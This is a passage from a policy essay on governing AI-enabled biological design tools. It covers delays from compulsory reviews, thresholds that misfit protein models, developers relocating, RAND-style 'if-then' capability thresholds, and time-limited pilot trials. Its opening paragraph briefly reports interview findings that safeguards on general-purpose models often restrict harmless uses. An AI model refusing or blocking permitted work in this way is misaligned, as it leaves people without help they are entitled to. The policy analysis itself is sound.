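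Rules could also slow useful work. Interviews in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that the safeguards on general-purpose models often restrict harmless uses. Compulsory reviews could add to this, and the effect would depend largely on their scope. A review that delayed each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database by three weeks would cause a combined delay of about 69 years, compared with about three and a half years if it applied to only 5% of them.

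People who know little biology may also write rules that don't work as intended. The EU's language test suits chatbots but works badly for protein models. Thresholds for computing power have a similar problem, since Epoch AI thinks progress in biological models depends more on the amount and quality of data. Virologists have said they want to help draft policy instead of commenting on finished texts, which would help avoid these problems.

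Developers could also move to places with weaker oversight. Hanke and colleagues raise this possibility but give no examples. Moving would be easy for a small team that works only on computers, and the tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries. It would be harder for a university group that depends on a national grant. The EU reduces the incentive to move by applying its law to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based, but this would not stop a developer from posting a model file anonymously.

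### Deciding what to make binding

Capability thresholds could let officials prepare strict rules without imposing them on everyone now. In RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues write that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI biology tools. They propose "if-then" policies, which officials could draft before a new capability appears.

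For example, a law could require developers to get a licence before releasing the weights of any tool that can reliably design a new virus capable of infecting people, once independent evaluators confirm that such a tool exists. Developers of harmless models would have no obligations under the law. But the first tool with this ability may already be public when evaluators test it. The law would therefore also need to require testing before release for any model that its developers expect to come close to this ability, which again means relying on their judgement.

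Some requirements can become binding before better tests exist, because they do not depend on agreement about how dangerous AI is. Funders could make every applicant answer the two questions that trigger a risk-benefit review, and governments could require laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

A general duty to evaluate biological models is not ready to become law. Developers still have no standard test to use, and a vague duty would produce paperwork that meets the legal requirement but gives biologists no useful information. Governments could first pay for trials in which willing laboratories go through reviews as if they were compulsory. Trump and colleagues suggest similar trials for delays before release, and Hanke and colleagues suggest them for risk-benefit reviews. The trials should record how many risky projects the reviews found, how many harmless ones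 they delayed and for how long.

The trials also need a deadline, because reviews that start as voluntary can easily stay that way. A government could announce at the start that reviews will become compulsory after two years for models above a stated level of risk, unless the trials show that reviews miss most risky projects or seriously delay harmless ones. It should name the people who will judge the results, including working biologists, and give the final rule an expiry date so that legislators have to re-examine the evidence.
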